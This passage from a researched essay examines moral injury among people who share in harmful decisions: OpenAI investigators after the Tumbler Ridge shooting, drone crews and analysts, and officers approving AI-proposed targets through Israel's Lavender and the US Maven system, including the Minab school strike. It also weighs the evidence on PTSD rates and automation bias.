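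OpenAI then filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes a filing in which the company says the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. This argument concerns where to hold the trial, but it also points to other institutions that might share the blame, which is the problem of many hands again, this time between a company and a province.

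The province did not accept the argument. On 21 September its attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced that British Columbia was itself suing OpenAI in California (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). It too alleges that OpenAI failed to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). No court seems to have ruled on OpenAI's motions yet.

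### What the staff have said

None of the employees who discussed the account seems to have spoken publicly under their own name. The *Journal*'s sources at the company were anonymous. The employees' public silence is hard to interpret because the plaintiffs may call them as witnesses, and any lawyer would probably advise them to say nothing.

Kwon has come closest to describing how the reviewers might feel. He told NPR that the people on these teams know they may have to make a decision they will "think about for the rest of their lives", and that he thinks about Tumbler Ridge every day. But he is an executive of the company on trial, and he was speaking about the teams in general. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at safety systems are the ones who make money from them. He was criticising the lack of regulation, and did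 not claim to have seen the account or to have suffered from the work.

There is no evidence that anyone involved has a moral injury. What an employee might feel would depend on facts that are still in dispute. If executives overruled an investigator to protect the company's image, that would come close to betrayal as Shay defines it. If they applied a bad rule in good faith, the investigator's position would be more like that of Jameton's nurse, who cannot do what she thinks is right.

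An employee who argued against calling the police would be in a different position. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called "agent-regret", which a bystander does not feel, and people would think less of him if he didn't. Reviewers at OpenAI have presumably closed other alarming cases that led to nothing, and forgotten them. A reviewer could have reasoned just as well about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 and still be unable to forget it.

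### Heavy responsibility and limited authority

Technology companies call this kind of work trust and safety. It includes writing rules, investigating users and looking for ways people could abuse a product. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) reports interviews, held between June 2023 and July 2024, with 47 people who do this work or used to. About three quarters of them had at least ten years' experience, and most were or had been managers or directors, so they had more choice and security than the moderators in Nairobi.

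An investigator whom the paper calls Corinne described getting perhaps six cases a day. She had to decide which was the most dangerous and how fast to act. She also had to be fair to the people under suspicion, and not act only to protect her employer from liability. Another interviewee, "Sam", said there was a "right way to be wrong". Since mistakes are inevitable, he thought a team should choose the ones it would regret least. For example, he would rather prevent physical harm to one person than spare another an inconvenience. Applied to Tumbler Ridge, this would favour calling the police, provided that an unnecessary police visit is only an inconvenience.

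Many interviewees lacked the authority to match these responsibilities. Colleagues elsewhere in the company often saw them as a cost or as people who block new products. Staff in Asia had only a few hours a day to reach the American executives who made the decisions. Interviewees also expected automation, outside vendors and regulation to leave them less room for judgment. "Isaiah" had believed his company was improving society, but later concluded that it did so only "as long as it benefited the business".

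Yet most of them liked the work. They most often said they did it to protect people, and many enjoyed the difficult problems and their colleagues. "Maisie" said she could look at images of child abuse if that was what it took to get the children out of danger. "Josh" was so disillusioned one Wednesday that he wondered what he was doing there, but he had got over it by the end of the week.

People tend to describe their own motives generously. Graham Denyer Willis, who interviewed 64 trust and safety professionals for a 2023 study, concluded that they mainly protect their companies. Shulruff and Menking disagree, but both views could be true of the same person. An investigator may care about users and still learn which recommendations her managers will accept.

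### Whether moral injury is a recurring condition

Skeadas and colleagues extend their claim about moral injury from moderators to all trust and safety staff, and call it "a recurring condition" of the work. In their view, the field attracts people with a strong sense of purpose, and employers may then praise and promote them for work that conflicts with their consciences. Perhaps more often, they think, staff watch a company neglect a harm it could reduce, while anyone who objects risks seeming disloyal to the team. Layoffs can make this worse, because those who leave know the protections they built may lapse.

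The interviews support much of this description. People joined to protect others and saw companies give safety a low priority. They also spoke of futility and despair, and "Carolyn" said that layoffs were hurting users and morale. The claim of a "recurring condition" is plausible if it means that the job repeatedly puts people in situations that could cause moral injury.

The claim that the injury itself is common has much less support. Shulruff and Menking did not ask about trauma, but interviewees still brought up hypervigilance, isolation, emotional shutdown and powerlessness. The paper does not list guilt or shame about their own decisions among these, and the term "moral injury" does not appear. Disillusionment like Isaiah's could be part of a moral injury, but it could also be an accurate opinion of his employer. Most interviewees still found meaning in the work, which is hard to reconcile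 with a lasting loss of meaning.

But this is only weak evidence that moral injury is rare. Shulruff and Menking found people through industry events and personal referrals, and all but two still worked in technology, in trust and safety or something close to it. Suppose one in ten people who enter the field suffers a moral injury, and three quarters of them leave, compared with a quarter of everyone else. Only about 3.6% of those who remain would be injured, or roughly two people in a sample of 47. Injured people might not mention it, particularly in an interview about the history of their profession. The interviewers also sent people their transcripts and let them remove anything they regretted saying.

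A good way to start the research that Skeadas and colleagues want would be to study people who have left the field. Researchers could also compare investigators whose recommendations to call the police were accepted with those whose managers overruled them, using a scale that asks for a description of the event. Most of the overruled cases will not have led to violence, so the comparison could show whether being overruled is harmful in itself or mainly when somebody dies.

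## Drone crews and the analysts who watch with them

The crew of an armed drone see the results of their decision within seconds. They have often watched the target for weeks, and after the strike they keep the camera on the site to find out who died. Researchers have surveyed these crews far more thoroughly than they have annotators, moderators or safety investigators. Nearly all the surveys asked about post-traumatic stress, though. There is less research on moral injury, although it is now growing.

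### Who watches a strike

The Reaper, a large armed drone flown by the American and British air forces, has a crew of three who may be thousands of miles away. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases the weapon. The sensor operator controls the camera and keeps a laser on the target until the missile lands. A mission intelligence coordinator passes information between these two and everyone else.

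A drone strike can involve many people besides the crew. Imagery analysts in another building study the same video and help work out who is in it. A commander gives permission to strike, often after a military lawyer has advised on whether it would be legal. The commander and lawyer may watch the live video too, or may rely on what others tell them. Communications staff often watch the same feed but have no say in the decision, as the anthropologist Georgia Butcher points out in DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025).

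The people involved in a drone strike do not all see the same amount of what comes before it. Tanner Yackley, a Reaper sensor operator and trainer for ten years, describes the long watch before a strike in *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, published by SOAA, an American special operations association. He would see a man play with his children, hug his wife and feed his goats, then walk two compounds over and build a bomb. A commander who joins for the last ten minutes may see none of the man's home life.

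The crew and analysts also see the most after a strike, because they have to assess the damage. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, describes a sensor operator, "Tom", who guided a missile onto a farmhouse after several weeks of surveillance. A wounded man ran out of the back with a motionless toddler over his shoulders. Tom developed PTSD, with nightmares and intrusive memories of the child's body. He also felt intense guilt and avoided birthday parties.

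"Jane", in the same paper, investigated accidents and unintended casualties, which meant watching the footage over and over. She took no part in any strike. After three years she became irritable and withdrawn, and later she had nightmares of being present at the events. She told her clinician that she couldn't have PTSD because she "just watched videos". She also felt guilty, but her case looks more like secondary traumatic stress, while Tom's probably combines PTSD with moral injury.

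### How many have post-traumatic stress

In a US Air Force survey of 670 drone operators in 2010, 5% scored at high risk of PTSD. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues then surveyed 1,084 operators online for *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014), and 47 (4.3%) reported the full pattern of PTSD symptoms, each at a moderate level or worse. Operators who worked more than 50 hours a week or had spent more than two years in the post were more likely to report this pattern.

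Only 49% of the operators replied. If those who didn't were twice as likely to have symptoms, the true rate would be about 6.6%. That is still below the 10% to 18% the paper gives for troops returning from deployment.

Wallace and Costello's *Eye in the sky* reviewed the American studies up to 2017 and put the rate of significant symptoms at 2% to 5%. The rate among intelligence staff who watched live combat video was near the bottom of this range, at 2.5%, compared with 2% among other staff in their units. However, they reported more general distress than their colleagues.

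Medical records give much lower figures, with fewer than 1% of Air Force drone operators diagnosed with PTSD. This may be partly because operators underreport symptoms to avoid the consequences of a diagnosis. Military personnel are two to four times as likely to report symptoms of a mental disorder in an anonymous survey as in a screening that identifies them, according to Wallace and Costello. Yackley said that taking a common type of antidepressant puts an operator on "non-flying status".

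The largest study, *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), relies on such records, so its reassuring result warrants some caution. It followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers between 2012 and 2014, including 2,856 who had worked as drone operators. About 3.3% of the operators had a PTSD diagnosis, compared with 6.9% of the others. After adjustment for age, aptitude, time since combat and other differences, the operators' risk of a new diagnosis was 34% lower.

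The comparison group was the rest of the enlisted Army, including infantry, so the operators' risk could be lower than theirs and still be high. Army operators may also do different work from Reaper crews. Some fly the Gray Eagle, which carries missiles, but others only watch or find targets. The operators were 35% less likely than other soldiers to take a PTSD screening test, and the scores of those who took it were not significantly different from other soldiers'. Nelson and colleagues adjusted for screening, but doctors could still have missed more cases among the operators because fewer were tested.

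The evidence is less clear on how drone crews compare with the crews of ordinary military aircraft. Norrholm and colleagues conclude that drone crews generally have more psychiatric symptoms. But they cite a study of Air Force records from 2003 to 2019, which found that pilots of both kinds had fewer mental health problems than people in other Air Force jobs, while drone support staff had about as many. Another study they describe sorted drone personnel into a distressed group and a healthy one. Imagery analysts and pilots who fired weapons were more common in the distressed group, and sensor operators in the healthy one. How directly people take part in a strike doesn't seem to explain who suffers, since many analysts never touch the controls.

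### Feeling responsible for bystanders

*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) is more relevant to the question of shared responsibility. It reports a survey of 715 American drone personnel who had all seen at least one traumatic event as it happened. Of these, 44 (6.15%) met the symptom criteria for PTSD. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.3%, because the survey excluded people who had seen nothing traumatic and used a newer checklist.

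Watching enemy forces kill civilian bystanders and feeling shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death each predicted who met the criteria. The more such events people reported, the more likely they were to meet the criteria, whether or not anyone had anticipated the risk.

Dividing up a harmful task may not protect the people who do it. A sensor operator can truthfully say that the pilot fired, the commander approved and the analysts identified the target. Yet some of those surveyed felt responsible and had symptoms, even though they had only a share in the decision.

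Sharing a decision could increase the total harm to the people who make it. Suppose that killing a bystander gives someone who acts alone a 6% chance of lasting symptoms, and that sharing the decision among twelve people halves this to 3% for each. The expected number of people with lasting symptoms rises from 0.06 to 0.36. Sharing would reduce the total only if each person's risk fell below 0.5%.

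However, the survey can't show that sharing responsibility causes harm. Nobody carries out a Reaper strike alone, so there was no group of sole decision-makers to compare. Respondents also reported only whether they *felt* shared responsibility. A commander who felt none because others shared the decision would have answered no, and his answer would not have counted as a case in which sharing helped. Sharing may have protected many people and failed to protect others.

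PTSD could also cause the feeling of responsibility, because people with PTSD often blame themselves for events they didn't control. The newer checklist includes blame and feelings such as guilt among the symptoms, so someone who feels responsible for a death scores higher for that reason alone. Watching the enemy kill bystanders also predicted symptoms, so some of the harm may come from seeing the deaths, whoever was responsible.

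A better study would compare people who watched the same strike on the same feed but had different amounts of control over it, such as a sensor operator and a communications technician. If the researchers had assessed them all before the strike, they could separate the effect of responsibility from the effect of the images.

### Measuring moral injury

In August 2026, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues presented the Air Force's own research in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (RPA stands for "remotely piloted aircraft"). They surveyed about 370 active-duty personnel on how often they had remotely seen each of 16 kinds of combat event and how much support they had from colleagues and leaders, and had them complete the Moral Injury Events Scale.

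Events that involved noncombatants or a sense of responsibility were especially strongly linked to moral injury scores, most of all to the part of the scale about witnessing wrongs. What people had seen mattered about twice as much as the support they had. Support from leaders was mainly related to feelings of betrayal, which fits Shay's account of moral injury.

These results agree with the 2019 survey, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The scale counts events rather than symptoms, and someone who has watched civilians die will probably agree that they have witnessed something wrong, so part of the link is close to measuring the same thing twice. The presentation also gives no rate of moral injury.

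The evidence that support protects people from the effects of what they see is even weaker. Colon Rivera and colleagues ran 128 analyses, of which about six should show a protective or similar effect by chance. Two to three times as many did, or roughly 13 to 19. But the analyses reused the same people's answers, so a single chance pattern could affect several results. The researchers also point out that people with the most morally injurious experiences may already have left.

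Interviews with ten members of Britain's Reaper force, seven men and three women, suggest possible reasons for such scores. The researchers traced the crew members' moral injury to traumatic footage, unwelcome sharing of experiences, poor psychological training and intense scrutiny. Interviews with ten people who agreed to discuss moral injury can't show how common it is. An air force could change two of these causes, the training and the scrutiny.

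Congress has now asked for better figures. Horsford (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*, proposed a study of drone personnel, including analysts, that would measure moral injury as well as PTSD, depression, anxiety and burnout. It would compare drone personnel with the crews of ordinary combat aircraft and with people in ground combat roles. A version became part of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to NGAUS's *FY26 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) reports that the Pentagon must also judge whether its mental health services suit drone crews.

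The Pentagon has a year from the signing to send Congress an unclassified report, and does not seem to have published any results as of early December 2026. Molly Campbell, a drone researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that the study would mostly look back at the long-distance strikes of the "war on terror". The study is unlikely to cover the small drones that soldiers in Ukraine fly into their targets at short range, because American forces have little experience with them. Its figures on moral injury will be hard to interpret if it uses a scale that counts events, as the Air Force's researchers did.

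### Does distance dull conscience?

Many early critics of armed drones expected the crews to feel too little. Philip Alston, then a United Nations investigator, warned in 2010 of a "PlayStation mentality" to killing. Others argued that "cubicle warriors" who saw only figures on a screen would do things they would never do on a battlefield.

Peter Lee, an ethicist and former Royal Air Force chaplain, had shared the assumption that drone crews must be morally disengaged. History seemed to support it. Lee's *The Distance Paradox* describes how weapons steadily moved airmen further from the people they killed. In 1918 the British pilot James McCudden shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards. By the Second World War, bombers flew as high as 25,000 feet, from where their crews could see a burning city but no individuals.

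He now thinks the Reaper reversed the trend. The crew are further from the target than any airmen before them, but at full magnification their view is similar to McCudden's at 100 yards. They also know much more about the target than McCudden could. Two American writers, Dave Blair and Karen House, call this "cognitive combat intimacy" and think it depends on how sharp the picture is and how long the crew have watched.

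Enemark, in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, gives three reasons why killing by drone might trouble an operator's conscience. The operator faces no physical danger, so he can't tell himself that he killed to stay alive. He moves between war and home every day. And watching a target on camera can make the operator see him as human again, after training and official language have dehumanized him. Enemark quotes Scott Swanson, who in 2001 fired the first missile from a drone on another continent and still remembered the body "flailing like a ragdoll" more than a decade later.

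Enemark set out to draw attention to this risk but did not measure it. The crews' accounts are good evidence that distance doesn't always dull conscience, but people who felt little have less reason to write memoirs. Sanderlin, in *Psychiatric Issues in Drone Operators*, lists shared responsibility for killing and the deaths of innocent people among the risk factors for PTSD, but reports that long surveillance by itself does not add to the risk.

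Some of the worst memories are of other people's violence. "Simmo", a British sensor operator, came back from a school trip with local children and, eighteen hours later, watched a man behead a prisoner and could do nothing to stop it. An American wing surgeon reported that nearly one in five Air Force imagery analysts had witnessed a rape in the past year. Yackley found it harder to forget what people on the ground did to each other than the results of a missile strike. These accounts describe trauma, and perhaps moral injury from failing to prevent a wrong, but they don't show that crews feel guilty about killing.

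The two sides are also partly discussing different things. The critics worried that crews would fire too readily, whereas Lee and Enemark mostly describe how crews feel about killing. A sensor operator could help kill people on weak evidence and then be troubled by it for years. To find out whether close watching makes crews more careful, researchers would need records showing whether crews declined to strike more often after watching a target for longer.

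### Crews who are well

*There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies* (Brookman-Byrne, 2020) is an interview with Lee about his research with the British Reaper squadrons. He had spoken to 45 serving crew members, 21 former ones and 24 spouses and partners, and had sat with crews during strikes. Almost all the crew members thought the work had affected them. A handful said it hadn't, and two of those had spouses who laughed at the claim.

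People can be affected by the work without being injured by it. Some had done the job for five years or more and seemed content, while others were close to burning out after one or two. One mission intelligence coordinator had helped to kill two Islamic State fighters, driven home in 38 minutes and found himself holding his baby. He later had mental health treatment, but he had no regrets and said he would do it again to protect troops or civilians. Lee found that people will put up with a lot of strain if they believe they are making a positive difference.

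None of the 90 said they regretted a particular strike or would take it back. They included "Jamie", who had taken part in a strike that accidentally killed four civilians in Afghanistan in 2011 and talked at length about how it had affected him. He may have felt agent-regret, like Williams's lorry driver, without thinking he had done wrong.

Lee had official access and calls himself a cautious advocate of military drones. Most of the crew members he interviewed were still serving and might have hesitated to tell a researcher that a strike was wrong. But their partners, whom he also interviewed, had less reason to protect the squadrons, and the interviews contain plenty of unflattering detail. The interviews are good evidence that people can help to kill others remotely, find it distressing and still believe they were right to do it.

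### Refusing a shot

British rules allow crews, and the pilot in particular, to refuse a shot. Crews can also abort a strike while the missile is in the air, for example if a civilian drives towards the target. The pilot therefore has much more power than a labeller who skips a photograph. A refusal may save someone's life, at least until another crew or aircraft can take the shot.

Lee suspects that this right to refuse helps explain why nobody he met regretted a strike. *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (Campbell, 2026) cites Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University. He said that moral injury could arise from "nominal responsibility without genuine control", which might become more common as AI speeds up decisions, but that nobody yet knows whether AI increases moral injury. If Lee and Kirkpatrick are right, a real power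 to refuse protects the crew as well as the people on the ground. An air force could test this by asking crew members whether they had felt able to say no.

"Jake", a sensor operator, hated the idea of killing. His first shot blew off a Taliban fighter's lower leg, and he could not take part in another lethal strike. It is hard to say whether this was conscientious refusal or the effect of trauma, and Jake himself may not have known. Other crew members found it harder to shoot as the number of strikes grew.

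Resignations are even harder to interpret. The US Air Force has struggled to find enough drone operators, and Enemark suggests that reluctance to kill by drone may be one reason. But the reports he cites attribute the shortage to long shifts and fatigue, which would also lead people with no moral objection to quit.

The right to refuse a shot does little for a pilot who objects to the whole campaign. He can decline to fire because a child is near the target, but he can't use that right to stop the Air Force from hunting people in a country where the United States is not openly at war. The best-known American objectors had this wider kind of complaint, and they took it outside the Air Force.

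### Going public

Brandon Bryant operated the sensors on American drones from 2007 to 2011 and was one of the first to speak publicly about the work. When an interviewer asked in 2013 whether he had PTSD, he said it was "more moral injury" and described a "spiritual and mental price" for doing his job as well as he could. This is a clearer statement of moral injury than any from the annotators, moderators or investigators discussed so far, although it is a self-description rather than a measurement.

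In November 2015, Bryant and three other Air Force veterans, Michael Haas, Stephen Lewis and Cian Westmoreland, wrote an open letter to President Obama. They argued that drone strikes killed innocent people and that the resulting hatred helped groups such as Islamic State recruit. Westmoreland, a communications technician, had helped set up a relay station in Afghanistan. He never flew a drone or aimed a missile, but an official appraisal credited his work with supporting more than 200 enemy kills, and he spoke publicly of his guilt. Some workers who build AI systems are about as far removed from the use of those systems as he was from the strikes, but his employer told him the result of his work.

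The strikes continued. In July 2016 Obama ordered the government to publish yearly figures for strikes outside the main war zones and the resulting deaths, but there is no evidence that the letter prompted the order. President Trump revoked the requirement in 2019.

Daniel Hale went further than the letter writers and released documents. As an Air Force intelligence analyst in Afghanistan in 2012, he helped locate targets by tracking their mobile phones. He later worked for a contractor, where he copied secret papers about the drone programme. He gave them to a reporter, and The Intercept published them in October 2015. One paper indicated that, during about five months of an operation in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten people killed in airstrikes were not the intended targets, though they were not necessarily civilians. The public had no other way of learning this figure.

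Hale pleaded guilty to one count under the Espionage Act in 2021, and a federal judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. In a letter to the judge, he described depression, PTSD and constant doubt about whether his part in the killings had been justified. At his sentencing he said he was there because he had stolen human lives, which were never his to take. The judge said Hale could have spoken out about the deaths of innocent people without taking any documents.

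The four letter writers spoke out without releasing secret papers and were never charged, but they could offer the public little evidence beyond their own word. Hale went to prison for releasing secret papers that proved what he said. As an analyst, he had no power to stop a strike, but he could expose the programme without anyone else's agreement.

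## Officers who approve targets proposed by AI

Israeli intelligence officers have described a system called Lavender that assessed most of the population of Gaza at once, whereas Daniel Hale helped to find people one at a time by tracking their mobile phones. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. An officer had to approve each name before a strike, and one officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each.

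Abraham (2024) published accounts from six officers in *‘Lavender’*, an article in +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run. All six had served in the war and worked directly with AI that picked people to kill. They are anonymous, and nobody outside the army has been able to compare their accounts with its records.

### How Lavender scored people

According to the officers, the army trained Lavender on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system looked for similar features in everyone else, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or often moving house. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target, so the army could get more targets without new intelligence by lowering the threshold.

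A source who had worked with the data scientists was bothered that they had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in the training data. A model trained on such labels may well mark other people as operatives because their calls and movements resemble a rescue worker's.

About two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why someone was listed. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 people listed, about 3,700 had little or no connection with the armed groups. The mistakes reportedly included police officers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone.

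The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name used the time mainly to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in these roles. This check catches few mistakes. It would miss a policeman who had bought a militant's old phone, for example. If 10 of every 100 names were wrong and two of those ten belonged to women, removing the two would leave eight wrong names among 98, an error rate of 8.2% instead of 10%. At this speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

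The 20-second figure is one person's estimate of their own practice, not an average for the army. Abraham's sources also said the army often bombed these men at home and, in the early weeks, accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said such tools only help analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

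However, some evidence for the scoring is on the record. Abraham reports that an officer who headed an AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a public lecture in 2023 about a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known ones. The same officer said that humans made the final decisions. The claim that officers barely checked the names rests much more heavily on the anonymous sources. Even if those sources are right, the army's description of its rules could be accurate, because officers under pressure may not follow them. Records of how long each file stayed open would help to show how closely officers checked the names.

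### How the machine made the work feel

The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target told Abraham that they had "zero added-value" as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval. Another said of Lavender, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Everyone in the unit, including this officer, had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October, and the officer trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

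Officers also described constant demands for more targets, and they often never learned what a strike had done. When the army attacked a junior militant whom Lavender had marked, it skipped the usual damage assessment to save time. Unlike a drone crew, the officers might therefore not know whether the man was dead or who had died with him.

These remarks suggest that the system could make killing easier to bear, but they don't show how the officers felt a year later. Nobody seems to have measured moral injury in targeting officers or published symptom rates for them like those for drone crews. The six may also have been more troubled than their colleagues, since they chose to talk to a journalist.

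### Maven in the Iran war

More has been documented about the American system, but very little of it concerns how its users felt. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. The system grew out of the Pentagon project that crowd workers had unknowingly labelled satellite images for.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. The user can then compare the aircraft and missiles within reach and order the strike in the same program. A language model, at first Anthropic's Claude, searches and summarises documents. In exercises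 in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but the exercise result measures output and does not measure how many targets were wrong.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In exercises, the army has set a faster goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which Vision of Humanity calculates as one every 3.6 seconds.

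These rates limit the time available for each target. If 20 reviewers had to get through 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, with one reviewer on each, they would have just under ten minutes per target. The rates aren't enough to work out how long anyone actually spent on a target, because many people work at once and planners had prepared some of the targets years before.

A person must approve every target, whether or not AI proposed it. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Sensitive targets may need approval from someone more senior. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, as saying in March that "humans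 will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI had cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds. These statements leave open how much people check a target before approving it.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to a UN fact-finding mission. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll.

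The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. By early 2016 Iran had walled it off and added separate entrances, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. American records still listed the site as military.

Several people or tools had a chance to catch the mistake. One analyst had questioned the military label as early as 2019, according to press reports cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026). A surveillance tool picked up the changes at the site, but the findings never reached the target database, according to CNN reporting cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The targeting software carried warnings that intelligence on Iranian sites was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start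 of the war, Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what sources told Bloomberg. They said that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. The military's specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts.

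Most of this comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own office. They disagree about the role of AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that the fault lay with the analysts who built the target list, and that software comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the error. Officials told the New York Times much the same in March. Bloomberg's account could also be true, because people could have left a wrong entry in the database and Maven could then have passed it on with a recommendation.

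The Pentagon could resolve some of the dispute by publishing the report that an officer from outside Central Command submitted in April. It had not done so by late October and does not seem to have done so since. Cohen also reports that commanders never ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review of the strike. One official replied that the independent investigation had replaced that review. The public still does not know who approved the school as a target.

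The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command has changed its procedures. Maven now flags inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the military's main databases. More warnings may help analysts, but they would not have stopped commanders who bypassed the warnings they already had. Barring strikes on any site with an outdated record until a named person has rechecked it would probably do more, though it would slow the campaign.

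### Trusting the machine or hiding behind it

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's suggestions. Someone may accept a wrong suggestion without looking for contrary evidence, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, used the Patriot air defence system as an example. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. The operators had about ten seconds to veto the computer's decision.

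Cummings also proposed that an interface can create a moral buffer, distancing operators so much from the consequences of their actions that they feel the machine decided, even when they had the last word. Unlike someone with automation bias, who believes the machine is right, an operator behind a moral buffer may suspect that it is wrong and approve anyway, since the mistake won't feel like their own.

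In a 2024 paper on "overtrust" in AI, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how readily people defer to AI. Participants controlling a simulated armed drone saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them was marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and did so about two thirds of the time in the larger of two experiments. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

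Following random advice was bound to make people less accurate. Someone who is right 70% of the time would do better by always deferring to a machine that is right 90% of the time. Deferring is a mistake mainly when the person could easily learn something missing from the machine's data, such as the presence of a playground on a supposed naval base.

Knowledge of AI may reduce the bias, but perhaps not at first. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not hold for officers, but it is a reason to check whether short training courses do more harm than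 good.

Automation bias explains less about the use of Lavender than one might expect. The army's own check had found that about one name in ten was wrong, and commanders decided that junior militants were not worth more of an officer's time. An officer who skips a check because the rules allow it may not be trusting the machine too much, and the same policy would have been just as dangerous if a clerk had compiled the list.

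One officer's remark that the machine "did it coldly" sounds like a description of a moral buffer, something that makes people feel less responsible for what they do. But the officer also thought the machine's judgment was better than a grieving soldier's, so the remark could also reflect trust in the machine. Experiments offer modest support for a buffer. Belgian cadets who played drone operators felt only slightly less responsible when an AI advised them.

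The evidence for automation bias at Minab is mixed. In one account, staff relied too much on Maven's list. In another, commanders bypassed a computer's warning, which is the opposite error. If both accounts are right, each error made the other more dangerous, because the staff may have assumed that a site on the list had passed the recheck their superiors had waived. Nobody can yet say whether a moral buffer played a part. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but according to Cohen's sources, only a handful of officers are allowed to see the details.

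Researchers could separate the two mechanisms by giving officers identical target files with a hidden mistake, and telling half that software had recommended the target and half that a colleague had. If the software group missed the mistake more often, that would suggest automation bias. If both groups missed it equally often but the software group felt less guilty on learning of it, that would suggest a buffer.

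### Refusing to take part

Some Israeli intelligence staff have refused to serve. In September 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200 declared in a public letter that they would not take part in operations against Palestinians. They objected to spying on people with no link to violence and using those people's secrets to turn them into informants. In June 2025, 41 officers and reservists in military intelligence announced that they would not take part in the war in Gaza. They accused the government of prolonging it for political reasons at the hostages' expense. As far as press reports show, neither group gave AI as a reason. The six sources who spoke to Abraham, a reporter, objected to how the army used AI, but it is not known whether any of them refused an assignment.

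The Nation reported in September 2026 that more US service members were asking about conscientious objector status. Nobody seems to have published how many of them mentioned AI, and the war itself would be reason enough to ask. Inquiries also don't necessarily lead to applications. Between 2002 and 2006, during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the US military processed only 425 applications and approved 224, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

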